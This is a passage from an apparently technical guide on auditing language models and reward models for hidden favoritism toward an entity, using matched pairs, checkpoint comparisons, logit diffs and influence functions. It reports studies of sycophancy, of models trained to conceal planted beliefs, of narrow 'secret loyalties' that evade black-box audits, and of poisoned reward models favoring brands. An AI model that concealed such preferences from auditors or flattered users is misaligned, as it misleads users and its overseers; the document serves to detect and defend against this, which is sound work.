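The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference of this size if it exists, which is called its power. The numerator is about 1.40, and dividing it by 0.05 and squaring the result gives about 780 comparisons. A 60 percent preference would take about 190 comparisons and a 52.5 percent preference about 3,100, since halving the gap from 50 percent roughly quadruples the number needed.

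Ties increase the number of pairs the investigator needs. If the model rates each car separately, many pairs will get equal ratings, which don't show which carmaker it prefers. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two outcomes differ. If 60 percent of pairs tie, the investigator needs about 1,950 pairs to get 780 that differ. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used between 766 and 2,500 pairs for each bias it tested and reported 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Even with that many pairs, the confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 included zero.

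The comparisons also have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one question shouldn't be counted as ten separate comparisons. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error on a real benchmark. An investigator would then need nine times as many comparisons for the same precision, or about 7,000 instead of 780. Asking the same question repeatedly helps less than writing new ones, because it averages out only the randomness in the model's answers. When the answer is a single word or letter, Miller recommends reading its probability directly, which removes that randomness.

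*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* showed that black-box testing can miss loyalties that operate only under narrow conditions, so failing to find a preference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Reading the curve over checkpoints

The next step is to ask every checkpoint the same questions and compare checkpoints by subtracting their scores question by question. If two checkpoints' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference.

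The earliest checkpoints are awkward to test because they have not learned to answer questions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that these checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question even after seeing five examples. Its main measurements instead compared the probabilities of two finished sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. An investigator could likewise compare "The car I would recommend is a Norvik" with the same sentence about a rival. Some names are more probable than others to begin with, so the change in this comparison between checkpoints is more informative than the result at any one checkpoint.

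Testing many checkpoints also produces false jumps. With 40 checkpoints there are 39 steps between neighbors, and about two of them will look significant at the 5 percent level by chance. A step that looks significant is worth testing again with new questions.

A preference already present in the pretrained model most likely came from the pretraining text. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 checkpoints and found this pattern for social stereotypes. In one model from the OLMo 2 family, whose developer publishes its checkpoints and training data, stereotyping rose most steeply within the first 7 percent of pretraining and changed little afterward. Similarly, Elbouanani and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions favored and disfavored the same named entities as their base models, but less strongly (an average magnitude of 0.346, compared with 0.432). However, a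 released "base" model may already have gone through mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, and the preference may have come from that stage.

A jump at SFT suggests that the example responses taught the preference. But another model may have written those examples, and a reward may have shaped that model, as could have happened with the outputs that DeepSeek reused. SFT can also reveal an existing preference by teaching the model to answer in a form that the test can score. The sentence-probability test helps show whether SFT created the preference or only revealed it, because this test doesn't depend on the model's ability to answer.

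If the favoritism jumps during reinforcement learning, the reward is the most likely cause. But the reward may only have amplified a slight preference the model already had, as when a reward gap of 0.4 raised Norvik's share of answers from 2 percent to 53 percent. The same jump would also appear if the reward favored only decisiveness and decisive answers tended to name Norvik.

A preference measured after a training stage may have come from an earlier stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) demonstrated this with survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. The study used SFT to produce eleven versions of a Llama model, whose agreement with the Democratic answer ranged from 0 to 99 percent, and then trained each version further on various mixtures of the two parties' answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced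 mixture removed the original preference in every version. DPO on a balanced mixture left most of it in place, and on some training paths that included GRPO no mixture could remove it. A model that favors someone after reinforcement learning may therefore have kept a preference it learned from SFT examples. To find a stage's effect, the investigator can compare the model with the checkpoint from immediately before that stage. A better test is to start the same stage from a checkpoint without the preference and see whether the preference appears.

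Finding the stage where a preference appeared does not show what in that stage caused it. Nguyen measured a preference for harmless over harmful tasks in two OLMo pipelines, both of which used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The preference jumped at DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct but stayed near its starting value throughout training in OLMo 3 32B Think. Nguyen attributes the jump to the content of the DPO pairs, because the Instruct pipeline's pairs ranked chat responses while the Think pipeline's contrasted strong reasoning with weak reasoning.

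### Two answers about sycophancy

Researchers have applied this method most thoroughly to sycophancy. Many had blamed training on human preferences for it without testing earlier checkpoints. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested checkpoints from each stage of three open training pipelines on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The Perez benchmark measures how often it agrees with the user's stated opinions. ELEPHANT measures flattering or evasive responses to people seeking advice. The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

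| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
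| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are largely responsible.

That reading fits most of the table, but the 92 percent figure understates the importance of the later stages. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50 on the Perez benchmark, so a share of the raw score counts points toward SFT that don't reflect sycophancy. The figure comes from Tülu 3, whose score rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training. Preference training contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third. The largest rise after SFT came in OLMo 3's final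 stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised its score on the same benchmark from 81.8 to 93.5 and more than tripled its odds of siding with the user. The study therefore weakens the case that preference data is to blame, but it doesn't rule out reward signals in general as a cause.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three pipelines, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The number of examples is an imperfect guide to each stage's influence because preference training learns from the difference between two responses, and the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected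 ones in all three pipelines. They also acknowledge that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data and had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appears at SFT may come from another model's reward signal.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) found that the rate at which OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer under pressure rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO, the preference stage. On SycEval, which also measures abandoned answers, DPO added only 3.3 points for the same model. Both studies found a decrease for Tülu 3 at this stage, so they disagree mainly about the size of the effect in OLMo 3.

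The choice of measure could produce this disagreement. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first, followed by a single challenge such as "That's wrong!" SycEval used up to four increasingly forceful objections, the last of which cited a source. The SFT checkpoint already gave way on 60.5 percent of SycEval's questions, compared with 12 percent of Blank and colleagues'. If DPO made a model abandon 20 more answers out of 100 under mild pressure, but the model would have abandoned 17 of those under a forceful objection even before DPO, the milder test would record a rise of 20 points and the harsher test a rise of 3. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

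The same thing can happen with brands. In Chu and Hou's test with ten identical products, the known brand received 100 percent of the recommendations, so a later reward that strengthened the preference could not have raised the score. An investigator can avoid this by measuring how large an advantage the rival needs to win half the time. If after SFT Norvik loses to a car rated 0.1 stars higher, but after reinforcement learning it loses only when the difference reaches 0.4 stars, the preference has grown, even though both checkpoints always choose Norvik when the ratings are equal.

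A measure of favoritism should also check whether the favored answer was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction. In three preference datasets, annotators favored the more agreeable response by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often most strongly where agreement was appropriate. A benchmark score that counts all agreement can therefore rise because a model has learned to agree with people who are right. The paper also gives evidence that a reward can contribute to inappropriate agreement. The researchers trained a small Llama model against an AI judge, and inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the judge's rubrics stressed values such as supportiveness than when they played those values down. They deliberately picked values likely to have this effect,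 so the figure doesn't estimate the effect of a typical rubric.

### When the entity is unknown

Matched pairs require a suspect. If users report only that a new model "seems to push certain products", the investigator can compare what two checkpoints are inclined to write. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives every token (a word or part of a word) before converting them into probabilities. Their simplest version works as follows:

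1. Run both models on the same 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and record their logits at the first 30 positions of each passage.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the earlier model's logits from the later model's, and note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

A model trained on documents about baking gives "cake" a somewhat higher score even in the middle of an unrelated article. The increase may be far too small for the word to appear in the output, but it recurs at thousands of positions, so neither model has to write anything about the hidden subject.

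Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then to conceal those beliefs. The method's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language, matched a belief about Kotlin code. In separate tests, the method found more relevant tokens than an earlier technique based on the models' internal activity, even when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated to the hidden subject.

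The findings depend on the text used. Spanish text brought out words for colors, which matched a belief about Spanish responses that English text had not revealed. An investigator who suspects favoritism in shopping advice should therefore include shopping questions as well as random web pages.

A name on the list needs further investigation, because a higher score for a word does not mean that the model likes what it refers to. The Kotlin belief, for example, was that reward models penalize a certain feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, whereas an investigator who sees "chocolate" has to guess why it is there. An unusual company name may be even harder to spot, since the model might split "Norvik" into "Nor" and "vik". These models had also learned from text about their hidden subjects, so the experiments do not show how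 well the method detects a preference that came from a reward.

The comparison needs only the two models' logits and a shared vocabulary, which checkpoints from one training run normally have. Comparing the checkpoints just before and just after reinforcement learning gives a list of names that became more prominent during that stage. Matched pairs can then show which of those names the model favors.

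## Testing the reward model or grader for the same preference

When favoritism rises sharply during reinforcement learning, the reward may be the cause. An investigator who has the reward model or grader can test this without training anything, by scoring two responses that differ only in the entity they mention and comparing the scores.

### Scoring one answer under two names

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a bias as an average over matched pairs:

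gap = E[r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)]

Here the feature is the entity's name, and the average is over prompts x and several pairs for each prompt. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher, counting ties as half.

Replacing "Norvik" with a rival's name tests for a preference between carmakers and takes only a find-and-replace command. Testing whether naming Norvik at all raises the score is harder, because someone has to rewrite the answer without the recommendation, and the rewrite may change other things. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits and used rewriting models from three companies, so that one rewriter's quirks would not be mistaken for a bias in the reward model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compared responses with and without the word "AI" on 1,000 prompts and used other reward models as a check. The reward model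 under study gave responses with the word an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for those without it, and preferred the version with the word 76.9 percent of the time. Four outside reward models more often preferred the version without it, so the "AI" responses were probably not just better written.

Swapping real names can also make an answer false. If Norvik offers a ten-year battery warranty and the rival offers five, a reward model may correctly score the rival's version lower because it states the wrong warranty length. Giving both products the same specifications in the prompt avoids this.

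Suppose an investigator collects 400 answers about cars, 100 on each of four topics, and makes three versions of each answer: one recommending Norvik, one recommending Halden, and one recommending Tessaro. Halden and Tessaro are fictitious rivals about as well known as Norvik, and the comparison between them is the control.

| Topic | Norvik minus Halden | Norvik's win rate | Halden minus Tessaro (control) | Expected share of Norvik answers after training |
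|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 0.00 | 51% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Family trips | 0.10 | 64% | −0.03 | 5% |
| Towing | 0.10 | 62% | 0.01 | 5% |
| Winter driving | 0.60 | 98% | 0.04 | 89% |
| All topics | 0.20 | 69% | 0.01 | 25% |

If the differences within a topic have a standard deviation of 0.3, each topic's average has a standard error of 0.03. The control gaps are then within the noise, while the gaps of 0.10 are more than three standard errors from zero. The control also shows that the reward model does not penalize Halden. If Halden had also scored 0.2 below Tessaro, the result would be better evidence of a bias against Halden than of a preference for Norvik.

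The last column applies the formula for the change in odds, with β = 0.1 and a base rate of 2 percent. Applying it to the average gap of 0.20 would predict a share of 13 percent. Applying it to each topic separately gives an overall share of 25 percent, nearly all of it from winter driving, so the investigator should report the topics separately. The prediction assumes that training uses the scores on the same scale and that the gap is constant within a topic. For GRPO, the investigator should compare the gap with the spread of scores among rollouts for one prompt. If the scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.6 adds about 1 to the advantage of a lone Norvik answer in a group of eight.

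The win rate can't replace the gap. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models with the same preference rankings are interchangeable under best-of-N, but not in training with a KL penalty. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, makes the broader claim that any two such reward models will produce the same trained model. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves all rankings and win rates unchanged but has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the example, where a gap of 0.10 raises Norvik from 2 percent to 5 percent, this change would raise it to 99.8 percent instead.

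Raw gaps from different reward models aren't comparable either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured the average size of the score difference between male and female versions of sentences about occupations. It was 0.002 for one reward model and 26.975 for another, mainly because the second uses a much wider scale.

### When the name is in the question

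The entity may appear in the prompt, as when a user asks "Is Norvik reliable?" Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this case for race and gender in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in describing someone as black or white, or as female or male, and kept the pairs where the difference should not affect the answer. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the policy they were about to train, set aside those that mentioned race or gender, and scored each of the others under both versions of its prompt with a leading open reward model from Skywork.

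The same response scored 0.24 higher on average under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.24 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. A constant bonus of this kind has no effect on GRPO, because it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average score.

However, the difference also depended on which prompt the response had come from. Responses sampled under white prompts scored 0.331 higher under the white version than under the black version, but those sampled under black prompts scored only 0.153 higher. If c is the constant bonus for white prompts and b is the bonus a response gets under the prompt it was written for, then c + b = 0.331 and c − b = 0.153, so c = 0.24 and b = 0.09. For gender, b is about 0.15. Demir and colleagues conclude that the reward model favors content tailored to the group in the prompt, which GRPO can reinforce. When they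 ran GRPO against this reward model, the policy learned to answer the two versions differently, and judge models gave it lower scores for equal treatment on all four criteria.

The same reasoning shows how to test a question about Norvik. The investigator needs a favorable and a critical answer, each scored under both names:

| | Favorable answer | Critical answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
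| Question names Norvik | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Question names Halden | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

Training depends on how much higher a favorable answer scores than a critical answer to the same question. That gap is 0.8 when the question is about Norvik and 0.2 when it is about Halden, so the bias is 0.6. Comparing only the favorable answers shows Norvik scoring 0.5 higher than Halden, but some of that difference may be a harmless bonus for the prompt.

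### What audits of reward models have found

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models and the rest policies whose preferences can be read as rewards. One of their tests used 2,123 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it. A highly ranked Skywork reward model preferred the sentence that contradicted the stereotype in 49 percent of pairs, which looks impartial. But the figure was 36 percent for gender, 42 percent for occupations, 57 percent for race and 60 percent for religion. A reward model that favored one company's cars and disfavored its phones could also look impartial in an overall test.

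Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. In the first test, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the gender stereotype more strongly than any of the other four models studied in depth. In a second test, which changed only the pronouns in a sentence, it had almost no preference between male and female versions. An investigator should therefore try several kinds of answer about Norvik, such as recommendations, comparisons and accounts of a recall. The wording of the prompt can also change the result. The Skywork model preferred the female version of a sentence in 27 percent of pairs, but in 39 percent when the prompt included an explicit request for a completion.

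A good benchmark score doesn't rule out a biased reward model. Among the 24 models with published scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, higher scores correlated with more accurate judgments about safety and morality (a rank correlation of 0.80). They also correlated with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), though mostly because some families of base models did better on both the benchmark and the stereotype tests. The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which could be chance, and scores were essentially uncorrelated with the size of the gender bias in the pronoun test. In a more extreme case, the reward models in *Best-of-Venom* kept their ordinary accuracy while strongly favoring Coca-Cola or Shell.

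Elle tested whose opinions reward models favor by using seven of them to score every possible answer to 493 American survey questions, then comparing the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups included Southerners and people with less formal education. Replacing a biased reward model with another may therefore leave the bias in place. Adding instructions to the prompt did not remove the biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by contrast, found significant differences in values among ten reward models, so an investigator can't assume that all reward models share a given leaning.

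The evidence on whether graders favor their own companies is fairly reassuring but narrow. Finke and Casper checked whether judge models rated answers about their own company's scandals as more or less favorable than other judges did. The estimated differences ranged from −0.005 for Anthropic to 0.016 for Alibaba, and none was statistically significant. The estimate for xAI was 0.003, although its models had shown the most favoritism when they wrote the answers. A model's favoritism as a writer is therefore a poor guide to its behavior as a judge. But these judges rated how favorable an answer was, while a grader used in training rates how good it is. Such a grader could accurately recognize praise of its maker and still reward it.

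Another check is to hide the name and see whether the grader's scores change. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat countries in political conflicts, two judge models rescored some pairs of responses with the countries' identities hidden, and the scores changed only slightly. Graders do worse on other features. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including gender and race, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

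### Finding a bias nobody suspected

If nobody knows which entity the reward favors, the investigator first needs a list of suspects. Wang and colleagues built an automatic search for biases of any kind:

1. A language model reads several responses to a prompt, with their rewards, and proposes features that may raise the score.
2. Another model adds each feature to some responses and removes it from others.
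3. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides which is better.
4. The search keeps features that the reward model prefers and the judge does not, generates variations on them, and tests again.

They applied it to a Skywork reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Ten biases held up on new prompts, including a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. In a related test, adding invented details to answers about events that never happened raised the score by 2.52, although the judge preferred the version with them only 16 percent of the time. None of the ten concerned a particular company or politician.

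The search could easily miss a preference for a carmaker such as Norvik. It keeps only features that count against a response in the judge's evaluation, and recommending Norvik shouldn't count against a response if the judge is impartial between carmakers or also favors Norvik. Rare features are also hard to find. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, the search was most likely to propose the right feature if many of the sampled responses had it and many lacked it. The search might never propose a carmaker that appears in one answer out of fifty. It is safer to extract every name from the policy's rollouts, add the names that became more prominent between checkpoints, and run the swap test on each. With 200 names and 100 pairs per name, this takes 40,000 scores, which is a small job compared with training a model.

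*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain a reward model's individual scores. Given two scored responses, the explainer proposes reasons why one scored higher, such as "uses more formal language". A rewriting model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes the test only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The explainer was first trained to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o, then trained with DPO to prefer reasons that pass over reasons that fail.

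On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, GPT-4o's reasons passed 35 to 38 percent of the time. The best trained explainers' reasons passed 48, 41 and 45 percent of the time, and those from an earlier method, which chose from a fixed list of features, passed 19 to 23 percent. More than half of the trained explainers' reasons still failed, and some of the passes were probably luck. If an irrelevant edit is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, a worthless reason passes both tests about a quarter of the time. An explanation from this method is therefore a hypothesis to check on many more pairs.

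For one reward model, the explanations pointed to six undesirable preferences, all about style: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, broadening the topic, assertive wording, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. The explainer also looks for reasons that generalize, so it might report that a biased reward model favors "recommends an established brand" when the model actually favors "recommends Norvik". Swapping Norvik for an equally established rival would distinguish between these two preferences.

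The findings still helped He and colleagues improve the reward model. They added the six features to rejected responses and retrained the model to reject those responses anyway. Its accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

### Biases that survive in strong reward models

Many of these stylistic preferences are common. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked, and found five persistent biases.

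- Length. An older reward model favored long answers. Several newer ones, trained to avoid this, had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.
- Confidence. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer.
- Agreement with the user. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models went along with the user 24 to 63 percent of the time.
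- Position. Accuracy varied by 2 to 28 percent with the place of the correct answer in a list.
- Writing style. Rewards depended slightly on how typical a response was of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

Fein and colleagues also tried a simple repair. They averaged a reward model's internal activity on examples with a feature and on examples without it, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and removed that direction before computing the score. This reduced the length and confidence biases and, in some models, the position bias. It did not work for agreement, because reducing a reward model's preference for answers that agree with mistaken users also reduced its preference for answers that agree with users who were right. They did not test the repair on a company's name.

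The confidence bias rewards decisive answers, so it would also help any company that the policy tends to name when it is being decisive.

### One test result, opposite outcomes

Developers who find a bias usually patch the reward, for instance by subtracting points for length. Lamparth and colleagues proved that testing the patched reward on a fixed set of responses can't show that the patch will help, whatever the test measures, and even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

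The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, patch, test responses, true quality and β. Every possible test gives the same result in all four, and only the starting policy differs. Yet training against the patched reward, compared with the original, has four different effects:

- It improves the policy and affects no other bias.
- It improves the policy but also shifts another bias.
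- It shifts another bias and does not improve the policy.
- It makes the policy worse without shifting another bias.

This is possible because the test assigns scores to responses chosen in advance, while the outcome of training also depends on how often the starting policy produces each kind of response.

The theorem concerns patches, but the same thing can happen in tests for favoritism. A reward model might score Norvik and its rivals identically in every swap, but score decisive answers 0.3 higher than hedged ones. Two policies start with 10 percent decisive answers and recommend Norvik 5 percent of the time, the first only in decisive answers and the second only in hedged ones. Training with β = 0.1 raises the share of decisive answers to 69 percent in both, but Norvik's share rises to 35 percent in the first and falls to less than 2 percent in the second.

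Lamparth and colleagues also observed a shift of this kind in real training. They trained a small Llama model using GRPO with a penalty for each token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, training left both unchanged. They then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

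They also proved that measurements on responses from the trained policies are enough to tell the four outcomes apart, as long as the tester tracks the other biases too. An investigator studying favoritism should therefore test the reward on the policy's own rollouts. Rollouts from the start of reinforcement learning are best. If nobody kept them, the investigator can sample new ones from the checkpoint saved just before it began. Swapping names in these rollouts measures the gap on text that the policy writes. The policy changes during training, so the investigator should repeat the test on rollouts from later checkpoints.

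In the example with decisive answers, swapping names would still reveal nothing, but best-of-N selection on the unaltered rollouts would show Norvik's share changing. If the investigator draws eight answers at a time and keeps the highest-scoring one, that share rises from 5 percent to about 28 percent for the first policy and falls to about 2 percent for the second. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running a check of this kind, or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. If Norvik gains with one and loses with the other, the cause is the combination of reward and policy.

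### Narrow conditions and several reward terms

A bias may appear only on certain topics. Wang and colleagues found that adding a list to an answer changed the Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 when users asked for how-to guides. Two of the 52 false beliefs in the model that Kocher and colleagues examined were that reward models favor compliments to the user in Chinese and penalize questions to the user in French. A reward's bias toward Norvik might be just as specific, appearing only in German or only when the user mentions a rival.

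Finding such a bias requires testing many combinations. Twenty topics in five languages make 100, and some may look significant by chance, so, as with checkpoints, the investigator should retest any significant result on new prompts. The policy's training prompts are the natural place to start, since the policy could not have learned anything from a condition that never occurred in training.

Many environments add several scores together, and each score needs its own test. The grader in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for example, gives an answer one score for helpfulness and another for political slant. If a helpfulness score were 0.3 higher for answers that praised one politician and a slant score were 0.3 lower for the same answers, the total would show no gap. The bias would appear in the total as soon as the developer reduced the weight of the slant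 score.

Even a seemingly neutral score, such as a length penalty, can favor one name over another. The largest length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment subtracts 0.08 per token. If the policy's tokenizer splits "Norvik" into two tokens but keeps "Halden" as one, an answer that names the carmaker five times loses 0.4 more when the carmaker is Norvik.

Swapping names can't reveal favoritism in a grader that checks answers against a key, because putting Halden where the key has Norvik makes the answer wrong. The investigator should instead count how often each company is the correct answer. If Norvik is correct in 300 of 1,000 shopping tasks and no rival is correct in more than 50, the policy can earn reward by guessing Norvik.

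## Finding where the reward model got its preference

If the swap test shows that a reward model scores Norvik above its rivals, that explains why the policy came to favor Norvik, but not why the reward model does. The reward model may have gotten the preference from its preference labels or from its base model. If the reward comes from a prompted grader, the preference may have come from the rubric or from the model that applies it.

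Labels are the easiest of these to trace. A reward model usually learns from a fixed file of labeled pairs, so removing one pair leaves the others as they were. Ordinary training-data attribution therefore applies to the reward model even where it does not apply to the policy. (*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) takes up the harder problem of scoring the policy's rollouts by their gradients.)

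### Scoring the preference pairs

Nobody can afford to retrain a reward model once for each of 100,000 pairs. An influence function estimates what retraining would do, using only the trained model and its data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to preference pairs. For a pair d and any quantity f that depends on the trained weights θ, the influence is

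I(d) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d; θ)

- ∇ℓ(d; θ) is the gradient of the loss on the pair, which shows how each weight affects that loss. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, it is −(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' rewards. Here p is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. A pair whose label the model already predicts with 99 percent confidence has almost no pull on the weights.
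- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all training pairs. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into an actual change in the weights, which is small in directions that many other pairs constrain.
- ∇f(θ) shows how the quantity of interest responds to a change in the weights.

Removing one pair d from n training pairs changes f by about −I(d)/n, where I(d) is the pair's influence on f. Min and colleagues set f to the loss on a small set of trusted pairs, so a pair with positive influence makes the reward model worse. An investigator of favoritism can instead set f to the average reward gap between Norvik and Halden answers, so that a pair with positive influence widens the gap.

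Suppose a reward model has a single weight θ, the bonus for naming Norvik. Annotators choose Norvik in 60 of 100 matched pairs, so as before the bonus is ln(1.5), or 0.405. The Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each pair in which annotators chose Norvik has a gradient of −0.4 and an influence of 0.4/0.24 = 1.67, so removing one should lower the bonus by 1.67/100, or 0.0167. Retraining on the other 99 pairs lowers it by 0.0168.

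All 60 of those pairs get the same score, including any in which the annotator had a good reason to choose Norvik. The formula identifies the pairs that push the gap up but not which labels are wrong, so the investigator has to look for what the high-scoring pairs have in common, such as an annotator, a date or a contractor. Suppose one annotator labeled 20 of the pairs and chose Norvik every time. By adding up the influences, the investigator would estimate that removing this annotator's work lowers the bonus by 0.33. The actual drop would be 0.405, to zero, because 40 choices would remain for each side. The estimate is less accurate for groups because it assumes that each removal has the same effect as the first.

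### How well it finds biased labels

Min and colleagues planted two biases in sets of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. To create the length bias, they switched 6.56 percent of the labels to favor the longer response. To create the sycophancy bias, they switched 4.17 percent to favor responses that two language models had rated more sycophantic. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on the altered data, then computed each training pair's influence on trusted pairs in which the better response was the shorter or less sycophantic one.

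A randomly chosen switched pair had a higher influence than a randomly chosen unswitched one 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for sycophancy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Methods based on the reward model's uncertainty about a label, or on a pair's distance from the trusted pairs in the model's internal activity, did not exceed 62 percent. Influence also identified more of the switched pairs than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms, though its lead over GPT-4o was small for length.

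Despite these figures, someone reviewing the data would have to check many pairs whose labels were not switched. Catching 80 percent of the labels switched for length means flagging about 5,500 pairs, only one in seven of which was switched. For sycophancy, it means flagging more than half of the dataset, and only about one in 16 flagged pairs was switched. However, the original annotators may have mislabeled some of the other flagged pairs. When Min and colleagues ran the length test on the original data, without switching any labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring pairs to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

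Correcting the labels worked but overshot. In the sycophancy experiment, Min and colleagues switched the 6.26 percent of labels with the highest influence, about 1.5 times as many as they had planted, and retrained the reward model. Accuracy on pairs in which the less sycophantic response was better rose from 56 to 72 percent, well above the 63 percent of a reward model trained on the original labels. Accuracy on pairs in which the more sycophantic response was better fell from 74 to 68 percent. The trusted pairs all favored the less sycophantic response, so the correction pushed the model in that direction. The investigator should stop correcting labels when the gap reaches zero, to avoid replacing a preference for Norvik with a prejudice against it.

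The method is practical for anyone who has the weights and the data. Most of the work is computing a gradient for each pair, and each gradient takes up 160 megabytes for this model. Min and colleagues compressed each one to 256 kilobytes, which cuts the storage for 100,000 pairs from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. This step took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences afterward took 92 seconds. An earlier method that does not compress the gradients needed 28.8 hours. The stored gradients can be reused, so testing a second carmaker would take little extra computation.

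Fifty trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from another dataset, the 80 percent fell to 62 percent. Matched pairs about Norvik should therefore resemble the prompts and responses in the reward model's training data. Even then, a preference for a carmaker may be harder to detect than a preference for length, because length varies in nearly every pair, while a carmaker may appear in only a few dozen.

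### Testing the scores by retraining

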